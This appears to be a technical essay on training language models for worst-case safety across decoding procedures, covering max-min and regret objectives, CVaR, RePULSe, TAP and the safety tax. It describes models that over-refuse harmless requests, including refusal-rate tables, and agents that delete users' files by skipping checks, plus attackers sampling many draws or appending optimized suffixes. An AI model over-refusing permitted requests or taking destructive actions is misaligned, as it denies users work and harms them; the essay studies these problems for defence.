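The corresponding approach for a policy is to fix whatever selectors might disagree about and leave the rest open. Selectors disagree about whether the model should comply with a dangerous request, so the policy should make almost every response to it a refusal. Any rule that picks among refusals returns a refusal. Answers to a harmless request can vary, because letting users choose among them does little harm. A policy that gives the same useless answer to everything also behaves the same under every procedure, so consistency alone is not enough. The curve is valuable because it still uses what the teacher knows.

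Alignment can fail when decisions come one at a time. In Frankel's example, a teacher must pass one of two students and fail the other, and must decide on the first before seeing the second. The school and the teacher agree if the first student is good or bad. If he is average, the school wants to fail him and the teacher wants to pass him, although they would agree if they could see both students. Selecting among complete responses is like grading with both students in view, while decoding token by token is like grading them in turn. A policy that behaves the same under every selection rule may therefore still behave differently under different decoders.

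### The worst equilibrium

The same rules can lead to different outcomes depending on what participants expect of each other. Suppose two workers share a project. Working costs each of them 5, and each receives 10 if both work and nothing otherwise. Both working is an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing only his own choice. Both staying idle is also an equilibrium, because a worker who works alone loses 5.

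Novikov distinguishes two ways to judge rules in such cases, by the best equilibrium for the designer or by the worst. An employer who judges by the worst equilibrium must expect no work. She can fix this by promising the first worker 6 if he works alone. The first worker then gains from working whatever the second does, so the second works too, and the employer never has to pay the 6.

In 2009, Bergemann and Morris showed when a designer can get close to a goal in every equilibrium, whatever the participants believe. Honesty must be each participant's best choice ex post, and the goal must treat two types alike if their choices could not distinguish them under any rules. The second condition has a counterpart in training. If an attacker sends the same request as an ordinary user, the policy must give both the same distribution of responses, so safety cannot depend on recognizing the attacker.

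Novikov adds that in incentive problems, arbitrarily small bonuses let a designer get the result she would otherwise get only if agents broke ties in her favor. Similarly, under greedy decoding, a model will start a refusal rather than a harmful answer if the refusal's first token is even slightly more likely. Sampling at temperature 1 would still pick the harmful token almost half the time, so a trainer who has to cover both procedures needs a much larger gap between the two probabilities.

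### Choosing among designs with the same guarantee

Max-min often leaves several designs tied. Mishra, Patil and Pavan (2026), in *Robust Procurement*, break such ties for a buyer who does not know a supplier's costs and needs a cautious authority to approve the contract. The buyer shortlists all contracts with the highest guarantee, then picks the one with the best expected result under her best guess about the world.

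As an illustration, suppose q units are worth 10q − q²/2 to the buyer. The supplier's cost per unit is between 2 and 5, and the designer thinks all values in this range are equally likely. The formulas of Mishra and colleagues then give:

| Contract | Expected value to the buyer | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Best expected value | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| 5 units from any supplier, for 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Two-step rule | 13.25 | 12.5 |

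The contract with the best expected value buys only 2 units from a supplier with a cost of 5. Buying so little at high cost discourages cheaper suppliers from overstating their costs, but it serves the buyer badly if high costs turn out to be common. The two-step contract is the same except that it never buys fewer than 5 units, the efficient quantity at the highest cost. It has the same guarantee as the simple contract and a higher expected value.

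This rule would help a trainer whose uncertainty set is so large that all policies tie, as they do when it contains worst-of-N for every N. Every policy would then be on the shortlist, and the trainer would choose among them by the expected case, which at least means doing ordinary alignment training. But the rule would add no protection against attackers.

Exact ties are less likely among trained models, but Mishra and colleagues also consider a looser shortlist that admits every design whose guarantee is at least a fraction γ of the best one. In the mathematics training run described earlier, max-min ranked epoch 20 above epoch 5 because its pass@1 was 37.7%, compared with 37.3% for epoch 5, although its pass@256 was 4.6 points lower. With γ = 0.98, both epochs make the shortlist. If some users draw once and the rest draw 256 times with a perfect verifier, epoch 5 has the higher expected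 value when the second group makes up more than 8% of users.

Data can also narrow the uncertainty set. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) combines mechanism design with distributionally robust optimization. In its main example, a company pays people to label images but cannot check the labels. The company estimates how the labelers' observations are related, sets payments that make honesty worthwhile for every distribution near the estimate, and shrinks this set of distributions as reports come in. With N labelers and T rounds, the total excess cost grows roughly as N√T, so the excess per round approaches zero as T grows.

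The method assumes that labelers' skills stay the same over time. A developer might make the same assumption about ordinary users and drop procedures they never use, but not about attackers, who adapt to defenses.

### The frontier between trust and distrust

A designer can also compare the guarantee with what might go right. Fudenberg and Liang do this for the adviser in the earlier example, where 40% of patients need treatment. The designer chooses which patient data to show it:

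| Data shown to the adviser | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Data that single out just under 20% of patients | about −0.2 | about 0.2 |
| Data that split patients 40% to 60% | −0.6 | 0.4 |

These three choices are the corners of the frontier, the set of designs that no other design matches or beats in both cases. The middle option works because the adviser's reports must be consistent with the known 40% rate. To justify treating the larger group, the adviser would have to report that at least half of it needs treatment. That would be at least 40% of all patients if the group made up 80% of them, and slightly more if the group were larger. The adviser can therefore mislead the designer only about the smaller group.

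The best choice depends on how much weight the designer gives the worst case. If the weight is less than a third, she should show the data that split patients 40% to 60%. If it is between a third and a half, the middle option is best, and if it is more than a half, she should show nothing.

A trainer can draw a similar frontier for policies but should use the expected value under likely use as the second measure, because it is more informative than the best case. In the example with three policies, the strict policy's best case is 0.8, which it reaches only when attackers are using it. If attackers account for 5% of use, the expected value is 0.775 for the permissive policy, 0.5 for the moderate one and 0.135 for the strict one. Their guarantees are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, respectively. The strict policy is worse than the other two on both measures, so the trainer has to choose between the permissive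 and moderate policies.

The middle option also resembles making harmful responses rare. Fudenberg and Liang's designer cannot control how the adviser uses the data, so she limits the share of patients it can affect. A trainer who cannot control how a selector uses the draws can likewise limit how often the draws contain harmful answers.

### Where the analogy fails

Carroll's guarantee depends on a worker who turns down any action that leaves him worse off. A decoder has no preferences, so it cannot do this. If a company sets the temperature to 2 by mistake, users may like the responses less than ordinary draws. The guarantee of 0.6 from the earlier example then no longer holds, because nobody chose the procedure for its results.

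A trainer also has less control over a policy than an employer has over a contract, which can specify the exact payment for every level of output and be enforced in court. The trainer can adjust the model's behavior only through examples and rewards, and cannot be sure how the model will respond to a request unlike those in training. Someone who downloads the weights can also retrain the model, which is like changing a contract after it has been signed.

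The people who choose decoders have preferences, and a company that serves its own model can influence their choices by charging for each draw. If each draw costs a cent, an attacker who needs a thousand draws to get one harmful answer pays $10, and cutting the harm rate tenfold raises the price to $100. If the weights are published, the developer can raise the attacker's cost only through training.

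## Computing the worst case during training

The max-min objective is hard to optimize. Under worst-of-N, mixing good policies can produce a bad one, so training can get stuck. Searching for the worst procedure may also take too long, and the harmful answers that determine the result hardly ever appear in the training samples.

### How value curves with the policy

Let F(t) be the probability that a single response has a reward of at most t, with rewards between 0 and 1. An equal mixture of two policies has the average of their two F's, so F is linear in π. The best of N draws has a reward of at most t only if all N draws do, and the worst of N has a reward above t only if all N draws do. The average rewards are therefore

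best-of-N:  ∫₀¹ ( 1 − F(t)^N ) dt

worst-of-N:  ∫₀¹ ( 1 − F(t) )^N dt

The expected reward under best-of-N is concave in π, so a mixture of two policies does at least as well as their average. Under worst-of-N it is convex, so the mixture does at most as well. CVaR is also convex, because the formula behind risk-conditioned fine-tuning expresses it as a maximum of functions that are linear in π, one for each cutoff η, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) makes the same argument for costs, where the signs are reversed and CVaR is concave.

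Convexity matters because training moves in small steps. Suppose the reference policy answers a request harmfully 20% of the time, and a developer trains against worst-of-100 with a KL weight β of 0.25. A refusal has reward 1 and a harmful answer 0. The attacker fails only if all 100 draws are refusals, which happens about twice in ten billion attempts. Cutting the harm rate to 19% barely raises the expected reward, so the KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference and the objective near 0. A policy that almost never answers harmfully would score 0.94, but no sequence of small improvements leads there. This is another reason to start with a small N and raise it gradually.

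A larger β makes the objective concave again, but it limits how much training can reduce the odds of a harmful answer. In this example, the objective is concave at every harm rate if β is at least (N − 1)(1 − 1/N)^(N−1), which is 1.27 for N = 4 and 36.6 for N = 100. At that minimum β, training can reduce the odds by a factor of at most 24 for N = 4 and 15 for N = 100.

### One policy or a random choice of model

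John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 gives conditions under which it doesn't matter whether the trainer or the opponent moves first. The value has to be concave in the trainer's choice and convex in the opponent's. When the trainer chooses a single policy, the value is concave in that choice if the set contains only single draws and best-of-N. Adding worst-of-N breaks the concavity, and the trainer can then do worse by moving first.

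Suppose a prompt has two possible readings and each response answers one of them. One opponent draws two responses and delivers one that misses the first reading if either does. A second opponent does the same for the second reading. A policy that answers the first reading with probability p succeeds against the first opponent only if both draws answer that reading, which happens with probability p². It succeeds against the second opponent with probability (1 − p)². The highest success rate it can guarantee against both is 25%, at p = ½. If the trainer knew how likely each opponent was, they could train the policy to always answer the reading that the likelier opponent attacks, and it would succeed at least half the time.

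The trainer can also guarantee 50% by building two models, one that always answers the first reading and one that always answers the second. The system flips a coin once and takes both draws from the chosen model. The draws then always agree, so it succeeds half the time against either opponent. The success rate is linear in the coin's probability, so the minimax theorem applies. But if the system flips a new coin for each draw, the draws can disagree, and the guarantee falls back to 25%.

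*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2024) studies the same effect in players who forget their own earlier moves. In one game, a penalty taker chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before the kick, when she no longer remembers her first choice. The shot works only if the two choices match. If she randomizes separately each time, she can guarantee a payoff of only 0, although she could get 1 if the goalkeeper had to commit first. If one coin flip settles both choices, she can guarantee 1. A policy sampled N times is like the forgetful player, because no draw depends on the others.

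A company could get the benefit of a single coin flip by permanently assigning each account to one model, but an attacker could get around this by opening several accounts.

### Reweighting a short list of procedures

For a list of m procedures, a trainer can find such a random choice of models by repeatedly giving more weight to whichever procedures have done worst. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, describe the method in terms of losses between 0 and 1:

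1. Give every procedure the same weight.
2. Train a model to minimize the weighted average loss.
3. Measure the model's loss under each procedure, and multiply that procedure's weight by exp(η · loss). Here η is a small step size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for n rounds, then choose one of the n models at random.

In the earlier example with a permissive, a moderate and a strict policy, equal weights favor the permissive policy. That policy does badly under attack, so the weight on attack rises until the strict policy becomes the better choice. The weights then hover around that point, and in the long run the method arrives at the same random mix of the permissive and strict policies as before.

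Step 2 does not need a perfect training method. Suppose training always gets within a factor c of the lowest possible weighted loss, and let v be the lowest worst-case loss that any single model can achieve. With a suitable step size, the random choice of model then satisfies

worst average loss ≤ c · v + √( 2 · log m / n )

The proof has two parts. First, the weights follow the worst procedure closely enough that the average weighted loss over the rounds is at most √(2 · log m / n) below the average loss under the single worst procedure. Second, some model has a loss of at most v under every procedure, so the weighted loss in each round is at most c · v.

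The number of rounds grows only with log m, so it rises slowly as the list gets longer. But with an error of 0.05, ten procedures require about 1,800 rounds and a thousand require about 5,500. If every round is a full training run, both are impractical for a large language model. Chen and colleagues tested the method on small networks that recognize handwritten digits under several kinds of image corruption. It did significantly better in the worst case than training for the average or for each corruption separately.

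The result is a set of n models, but most developers want to release just one. Chen and colleagues prove that finding a single solution with the same guarantee is NP-hard in general, even if step 2 is exact. But if each loss is convex in the model's predictions, the trainer can get one by averaging the predictions of all n models. This works for single draws and best-of-N, whose values are concave in π, but not for worst-of-N, as the example with two readings shows.

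Group DRO applies the same idea within one training run, updating the group weights while the model learns. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for mathematics problems, grouped by how often the current model solves them within eight attempts. Problems change groups as the model improves. The method raises the weight of groups with a high average loss, instead of a high total loss, so that large groups of easy problems don't dominate.

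This raised pass@8 by a relative 9.7%, 13.1% and 9.0% over GRPO on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. A separate method gained about as much by keeping the weights equal and giving harder groups a larger share of the same total number of samples. The theory covers a smoothed version of the worst-group loss, which also gives some weight to the other groups.

These groups consist of prompts, but a trainer could instead use one group per inference procedure. The number of draws needed would depend on which procedures are included. A batch of 64 draws at one temperature provides estimates for best-of-N and worst-of-N at every N up to 64, but each additional temperature needs its own draws. Reweighting doesn't help if one procedure is always the worst, as the largest N is when all the procedures are worst-of-N with the same reward.

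### When the opponent has continuous choices

Some sets of procedures are too large to list. For example, the opponent might be a neural network that adjusts the policy's probabilities at every token. The usual approach is then gradient descent-ascent, in which the trainer takes small steps to lower the loss and the opponent takes small steps to raise it. This may never converge. If the loss is x · y, where the trainer controls x and the opponent controls y, they circle the solution at x = y = 0 without reaching it.

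No algorithm can avoid this difficulty in general. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether even an approximate min-max point exists. An approximate local min-max point, where neither player can gain much by a small change, always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient algorithm is known.

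The 2020 proof relied on constraints that link the two players' choices, and a trainer and a decoder have no such link. Three papers from 2026 deal with players who choose independently:

- Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, prove that finding an approximate local solution is still PPAD-hard.
- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, prove that the number of times an algorithm must evaluate the loss or its gradient can grow exponentially with the number of variables. This holds however much computing the algorithm does between evaluations.
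- Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, find a weaker form of hardness even when each player controls a single number. For an accuracy of ε, a deterministic algorithm may need on the order of 1/√ε evaluations.

The last bound is mild, since increasing accuracy a million times takes only about a thousand times more evaluations. The exponential bound is a serious obstacle because language models have billions of variables.

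However, these results concern the hardest possible loss functions. Finding the best weights for an ordinary neural network is also intractable in the worst case, yet training usually works well. So the theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that a particular training run will fail.

A short list of procedures avoids the exponential bound. Once the policy is fixed, the opponent's average loss is linear in the weights he gives the procedures, and Bernasconi and colleagues note that algorithms can find a suitable local solution to such problems in polynomially many evaluations. A trainer who wants to cover every temperature from 0 to 1 may therefore do better with a list of 21 temperatures, 0.05 apart, than with an opponent who adjusts the temperature by gradient steps. The trainer would still have to check that the policy doesn't fail between the listed temperatures.

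### Learning from the worst responses

A response with probability p appears on average once in 1/p draws, so if a harmful answer has probability one in 10,000, most training runs will contain few examples of it for any given prompt. CVaR makes the most of those that do appear. With the KL penalty left out, its gradient at the best cutoff η is

∇ CVaR_α = −(1/α) · E[ max(η − r, 0) · ∇ log π(y|x) ]

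Training lowers the probability of each response below the cutoff in proportion to its shortfall, and responses above the cutoff have no direct effect. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and α = ¼, the cutoff is 0.5. A response with reward 0 therefore gets a weight of −2 and all others get zero.

The trainer also has to learn the cutoff. In the method Liu and colleagues use for risk-conditioned fine-tuning, each response above the predicted cutoff raises it by one unit, and each response below lowers it by 1/α − 1 units. With α = 1%, that is 99 units, so these changes balance when 1% of responses are below the cutoff. They prove that the policy and the cutoff converge to a stationary point, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of steps. Since CVaR is convex in π, the stationary point may be far from the best policy.

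At α = 1%, 99 of every 100 draws contribute nothing, and the formula multiplies the remaining one by 100, which makes the updates noisy. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) reduces this waste by adding the gradients of individual quantiles in the tail. CVaR is the average of these quantiles, so the objective stays the same. The method learned from fewer samples in tests on standard reinforcement learning tasks. For evaluation, *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) starts with a uniform pilot sample, estimates which steps of a language-model workflow most influence the CVaR estimate, and uses most of the remaining budget on those steps.

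CVaR is also sensitive to judging errors. Shapiro and Li show that if losses have no upper limit, changing an arbitrarily small share of outcomes can change CVaR by any amount. With rewards between 0 and 1, the change is at most the share of wrong scores divided by α. If a policy always refuses but the judge wrongly scores 0.5% of refusals as harmful, CVaR at 1% gives a harm rate of 50%, and training would mostly respond to the judge's mistakes.

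### A second model that proposes bad outputs

As the policy improves, ordinary reinforcement learning draws fewer and fewer bad responses to learn from. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this with RePULSe, which trains a second model to produce bad responses. Its target distribution is

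σ(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · exp( −b · r(x, y) )

where b > 0 controls how strongly the target favors low rewards. This has the same form as the worst distribution in a KL ball. Suppose harmful answers have reward 0 and probability 0.1%, while all others have reward 1. With b = 7, harmful answers make up 52% of the target, so a sample of two contains one on average instead of a sample of a thousand.

At each step, RePULSe draws one set of responses from the policy and another from the second model. It uses the first set for an ordinary reinforcement learning update. It weights the second set to correct for differences between the second model and the target, then lowers the policy's probability of producing those responses. The second model also keeps learning, because the target changes with the policy. Its training objective favors covering many kinds of bad response over producing one kind reliably.

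Each update takes about twice as much computing as ordinary training. To make the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the policy. They ran three tests:

| Model | Longest response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2, one prompt | 2 tokens | Much lower probability of bad words, with nearly the same average reward |
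| SmolLM, 135 million parameters | 20 tokens | Better trade-off between average reward and bad outputs when bad outputs were rare |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 100 tokens | Better trade-off |

In the first test, the responses were short enough to calculate the exact probability of a bad output. Standard methods lowered that probability quickly and then stopped, while RePULSe kept lowering it. In the other two tests, RePULSe also seemed to reduce the success of attacks that append an optimized suffix to the prompt, though only ten prompts were tested per model.

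These models are very small and their responses very short by current standards, and RePULSe's advantage depended on the policy having nearly finished learning. With a weaker KL penalty, which makes learning take longer, RePULSe still beat ordinary methods trained for the same number of passes through the data. But it did much worse than ordinary methods trained for twice as many passes, which use about the same amount of computing as RePULSe. A well-aligned starting model may also produce too few bad responses for the second model to learn from. Anyone who stole a capable second model would have a model trained to be harmful.

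### Weighting outcomes by how bad they are

*TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses similar exponential weights without a second model. It studies agents (models that act through tools such as file systems) on harmless requests with a hidden risk. For example, an agent asked to free up disk space may delete files the user still needs. Checking first would avoid this but reduces the reward slightly each time. Acting directly therefore has a higher average reward, so ordinary training teaches the agent to skip the check.

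Their method, tail-aware post-training (TAP), starts from the entropic risk measure, which values a policy at

−(1/b) · log E[ exp( −b · r ) ]

*Monetary Measures of Risk* (2018) gives an equivalent form. In terms of rewards, it is a worst case like the one over a KL ball, except that the opponent incurs a penalty of 1/b for each unit of KL divergence instead of facing a fixed limit. Like CVaR, the measure is convex in π.

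For a group of G responses to the same prompt, the gradient gives response i the weight

w_i = exp( −b · r_i ) / Σ_j exp( −b · r_j )

and training raises or lowers its probability in proportion to 1 − G · w_i. Consider eight attempts at a task: one causes harm and has reward −1, five act directly and succeed with reward 1, and two check first and have reward 0.8. With b = 2, the harmful attempt gets 87% of the weight.

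Dong and colleagues found a flaw in this plain version. The weights depend on b times the spread of rewards in the group, and the spread shrinks as the policy's responses become more alike. If the eight rewards were ten times closer together, the harmful attempt would get only 17% of the weight, close to the 12.5% it would get if all eight counted equally. Training would gradually return to maximizing the average reward. TAP therefore subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation before computing the weights. The harmful attempt then gets 98% of the weight with either spread.

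The table shows how often agents caused harm when the hidden risk was present, on a benchmark of 1,295 tasks that Dong and colleagues built:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | TAP without the fix | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 71.9% | 66.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 90.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% | 56.9% |

TAP was the safest in every row, and without the fix two of the three models became more harmful than before training. Making the penalty for harm eight times larger under GRPO barely helped, because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, and harm stayed between 94% and 96%. On a second benchmark, TAP reduced harm to 0%, 27.9% and 25.4%, while GRPO raised it to at least 86%. When there was no hidden risk, TAP usually completed about as many tasks as GRPO, but on the second benchmark OLMo completed 74.6% with TAP and 84.6% with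 GRPO.

Even so, agents trained with TAP still caused harm in more than half of the risky cases on the first benchmark. The fix may be part of the reason. In a group where nothing goes wrong, the attempts that check first have the lowest rewards. If six attempts succeed directly with reward 1 and two check first with reward 0.8, the two that check get 97% of the combined weight with the fix and 33% without it. TAP then discourages checking, so it needs enough groups in which harm occurs. Dong and colleagues made the risk appear in 40% of training episodes instead of roughly 10%, and reweighted the results to match the lower rate.

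A trainer can raise the rate this way only if the danger comes from the environment. If it comes from a rare response by the model itself, TAP has nothing to reweight until that response is sampled. RePULSe is designed to find such responses, so a trainer could combine the two methods, although neither paper tests this.

### Which method suits which set

| Set of procedures | Method | Extra computing | Guarantee |
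|---|---|---|---|
| One procedure, or a set that reduces to one | Train for that procedure | Several draws per prompt | Near the optimum for best-of-N, a local optimum for worst-of-N |
| Short list, retraining each round | Multiplicative weights | About 1,800 training runs for ten procedures and an error of 0.05 | Close to the best worst case, but only for a random choice among whole models |
| Short list, one training run | Group DRO | New draws for each temperature | For a smoothed worst case; a local solution for neural networks |
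| Continuous choices | Gradient descent-ascent | Gradient steps for the opponent as well | None in general |
| Any selection from N draws | CVaR gradient with α = 1/N | About N draws for each useful one | Convergence to a stationary point |
| Shifts toward low-reward responses | RePULSe | About twice as much per update | None; tests on small models |
| Shifts toward low-reward outcomes | TAP | Almost none | None; tests on three models |

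## What caution costs

Training for the worst case can make a model worse for ordinary users in three ways. Its responses may earn less reward under the procedure those users have. It may refuse harmless requests. Its responses may also become so alike that choosing among them by best-of-N or majority vote makes little difference. All three problems tend to grow as the trainer adds harsher procedures to the uncertainty set.

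### The three costs in a small example

Suppose a user asks about safe doses of a common painkiller, and the trainer has three candidate policies for this request. A dangerous answer has reward 0, and a refusal has reward 0.2.

| Policy | Rewards of its responses | One draw | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 1 (50%), 0.6 (45%), 0 (5%) | 0.77 | 0.975 |
| Standard | 0.7 (99%), 0 (1%) | 0.693 | 0.70 |
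| Refusal | 0.2 (always) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Let the set contain worst-of-N for every N up to M, so that its worst case is worst-of-M. The policies' values are then

- varied: 0.6 · 0.95^M + 0.4 · 0.5^M
- standard: 0.7 · 0.99^M
- refusal: 0.2

The varied policy is best only at M = 1. The standard policy is best from M = 2 to M = 124, and refusal is best from M = 125 onward. Mixing the policies doesn't help, because the value under worst-of-M is convex.

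If a trainer picks the standard policy instead of the varied one, users who draw one response get 0.077 less value, and users who take the best of four get 0.275 less. The second loss is larger because drawing four responses adds 0.205 to the value of the varied policy but only 0.007 to that of the standard one. At M = 125, the model starts refusing a harmless question, and the value falls to 0.2 for all users.

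The same arithmetic shows how refusals spread to other requests. If the standard answer to a request is dangerous with probability h, answering beats refusing only when

h < 1 − (0.2/0.7)^(1/M)

This limit is 11.8% for M = 10, 1.2% for M = 100 and 0.13% for M = 1,000. Each tenfold increase in M therefore makes the model refuse harmless requests on which it is about ten times as reliable as those it refused before. Under CVaR at level 1/M, which is stricter, the model refuses the painkiller question when M is 72 or more.

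Majority voting also stops helping when a policy always gives the same answer to a problem. If a policy has a 60% chance of answering each problem correctly, a vote among five draws is right at least 68% of the time. If the policy instead gives one fixed answer per problem and is right on 60% of problems, its accuracy stays at 60% however many votes the system collects.

### What developers have measured

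Researchers call the loss of ability from safety training the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's reasoning performance relative to the same model before safety training. The size of the tax depends heavily on the training method. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that retraining all of a model's weights often weakens its reasoning sharply. LoRA, which trains only a small correction to the weights, made models about as safe as full retraining did and kept their reasoning close to the original. Updating 16 middle layers was often enough. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that shorter reasoning examples also improve the trade-off between safety and reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that developers should measure safety and usefulness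 together instead of assuming that one must fall when the other rises.

Refusals of harmless requests vary even more. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models. These are five of their results on OR-Bench, a test that includes harmless requests with alarming wording:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
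| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. By contrast, *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of 32 models in which safety scores and refusals of harmless requests had a rank correlation of 0.89. The two results come from different models and tests, and both could be right if well-trained models face a real trade-off while poorly trained ones, such as Airavata, do badly on both measures. Neither correlation measures what more safety training would do to a given model, although Qwen's figures show that a model can have low rates of both refusals and unsafe answers.

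Al Hasan and Biswas used only greedy decoding, so their unsafe rates may leave out rare answers that sampling would produce. The earlier A2D experiments varied the decoding order, but the changes in compliance were too small to distinguish from chance.

Earlier safety training and better filters can reduce needless refusals. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that models complied with more harmless requests when safety training began earlier in pretraining. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* says the company's first filters, which run separately from the model, raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38% and computing by 23.7%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the replacement refuses 0.05% of production traffic and needs a fortieth of the computing of their baseline filter.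 Such filters don't protect models whose weights have been published.

### Why regret is less pessimistic

A trainer can also reduce the downside of caution by minimizing the largest regret instead of maximizing the lowest value. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, show the difference with a learner who must predict a number and is penalized by the squared error. The learner doesn't know whether the outcome is always 0.1 or a coin flip between 0 and 1.

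| Prediction | Loss if always 0.1 | Loss if coin flip | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO chooses 0.6 because both predictions have their higher loss on the coin flip, and 0.6 does slightly better there. But 0.25 of that loss is chance, which no prediction can remove. Regret subtracts that 0.25, which makes 0.3 the better choice. Almost every policy does badly under worst-of-1,000, just as every prediction does on the coin flip.

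Minimizing regret can lead to the opposite mistake. In another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, option A has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 in two situations, option B has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4, and option C has losses of 0 and 1. DRO picks B, which is far better overall than A. Minimax regret picks A because its loss in the first situation is slightly closer to C's.

A larger set of distributions also requires more data. Suppose no distribution in the set makes any outcome more than B times as likely as it is in the training data. Then the worst-case regret of Agarwal and Zhang's method exceeds the lowest possible by at most an amount proportional to B/√n, where n is the number of examples. If B rises from 4 to 100, the same guarantee requires 625 times as many examples.

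### Regret when the reward is uncertain

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) applies minimax regret to alignment training. It treats the reward, rather than the inference procedure, as uncertain. A reward model learns from a limited number of human judgments, so people's true average ratings may differ from its scores. The method starts with a Wasserstein ball of possible reward distributions. Only each response's average reward affects a policy's value, so the ball reduces to the condition that, for each prompt, the true rewards can differ from the scores by at most δ in total.

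Let r_i be the score of response i and π_i its probability. The two criteria are then

worst-case value:  Σ π_i · r_i − δ · max_i π_i

worst-case regret:  δ + max_i ( r_i − δ · π_i ) − Σ π_i · r_i

The opponent can lower the value by subtracting δ from the reward of the policy's most likely response. If the goal is to raise the regret, the opponent instead adds δ to the reward of a high-scoring response that the policy rarely gives. This raises the value of the best alternative by δ but the policy's value by only δ · π_i, where π_i is the probability that the policy gives that response.

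The policy with the lowest worst-case regret follows what Wang and colleagues call a water-filling rule. Each response below the top one gets probability (r_i − t)/δ if its score exceeds a threshold t, and the top response gets the rest. A larger δ lowers the threshold, so more responses get some probability. For three responses with scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.2, the best policies are:

| δ | Highest worst-case value | Lowest worst-case regret |
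|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 70%, 30%, 0% |
| 1.5 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 56%, 42%, 2% |
| 5 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 40%, 36%, 24% |

The penalty on value depends on the size of the highest probability but not on which response has it, so DRO evens out the probabilities and discards much of the information in the scores. The regret policy keeps more probability on the best responses. Wang and colleagues prove that if the scores rank all responses correctly, the regret policy's true reward is at least as high as the DRO policy's. That condition fails under reward hacking, where bad responses get top scores. With a large enough δ, the regret policy also gives all responses equal probability, so a language model would produce random text.

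The opponent has a separate budget δ for each prompt. If the trainer can also set the policy's responses to each prompt independently, the overall worst-case regret is the average of the worst-case regrets on individual prompts, and the trainer can minimize each one separately. A real model shares its weights across prompts, so it can only approximate these solutions.

During training, the method gives each sampled response a bonus proportional to the estimated chance that the opponent will target it. The rest is ordinary GRPO without a KL penalty. The budget grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, where the reward model is more reliable.

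Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and measured quality with a second reward model that was not used in training. The best improvement during training was 1.43 for the regret method, 1.27 for GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for DRO. DRO's caution about value therefore reduced the improvement on balance. A simpler regret method, which gave the whole bonus to one response, reached only 1.17, so the regret method's advantage over GRPO depended on how it distributed the bonus. The second reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and the experiments did not include attackers.

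### Regret when the procedure is uncertain

These formulas would no longer hold if the uncertainty were about procedures, because they require the average reward to be linear in π, and the value under best-of-N or worst-of-N is not linear in π. The trainer would also need to know the best attainable value under every procedure. The problem could still be solved separately for each prompt if the opponent could switch procedures between prompts, but not if one procedure applied to all prompts.

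The two kinds of uncertainty also affect variety in opposite ways. Hedging against uncertain rewards spreads probability over more responses, whereas the trainer in the painkiller example gave up the varied policy to prepare for worst-of-N. A trainer who hedges against both has to balance these effects.

Suppose the painkiller set contains one draw, best-of-4 and worst-of-200. The regrets are:

| Policy | One draw | Best-of-4 | Worst-of-200 |
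|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Standard | 0.077 | 0.275 | 0.106 |
| Refusal | 0.570 | 0.775 | 0 |

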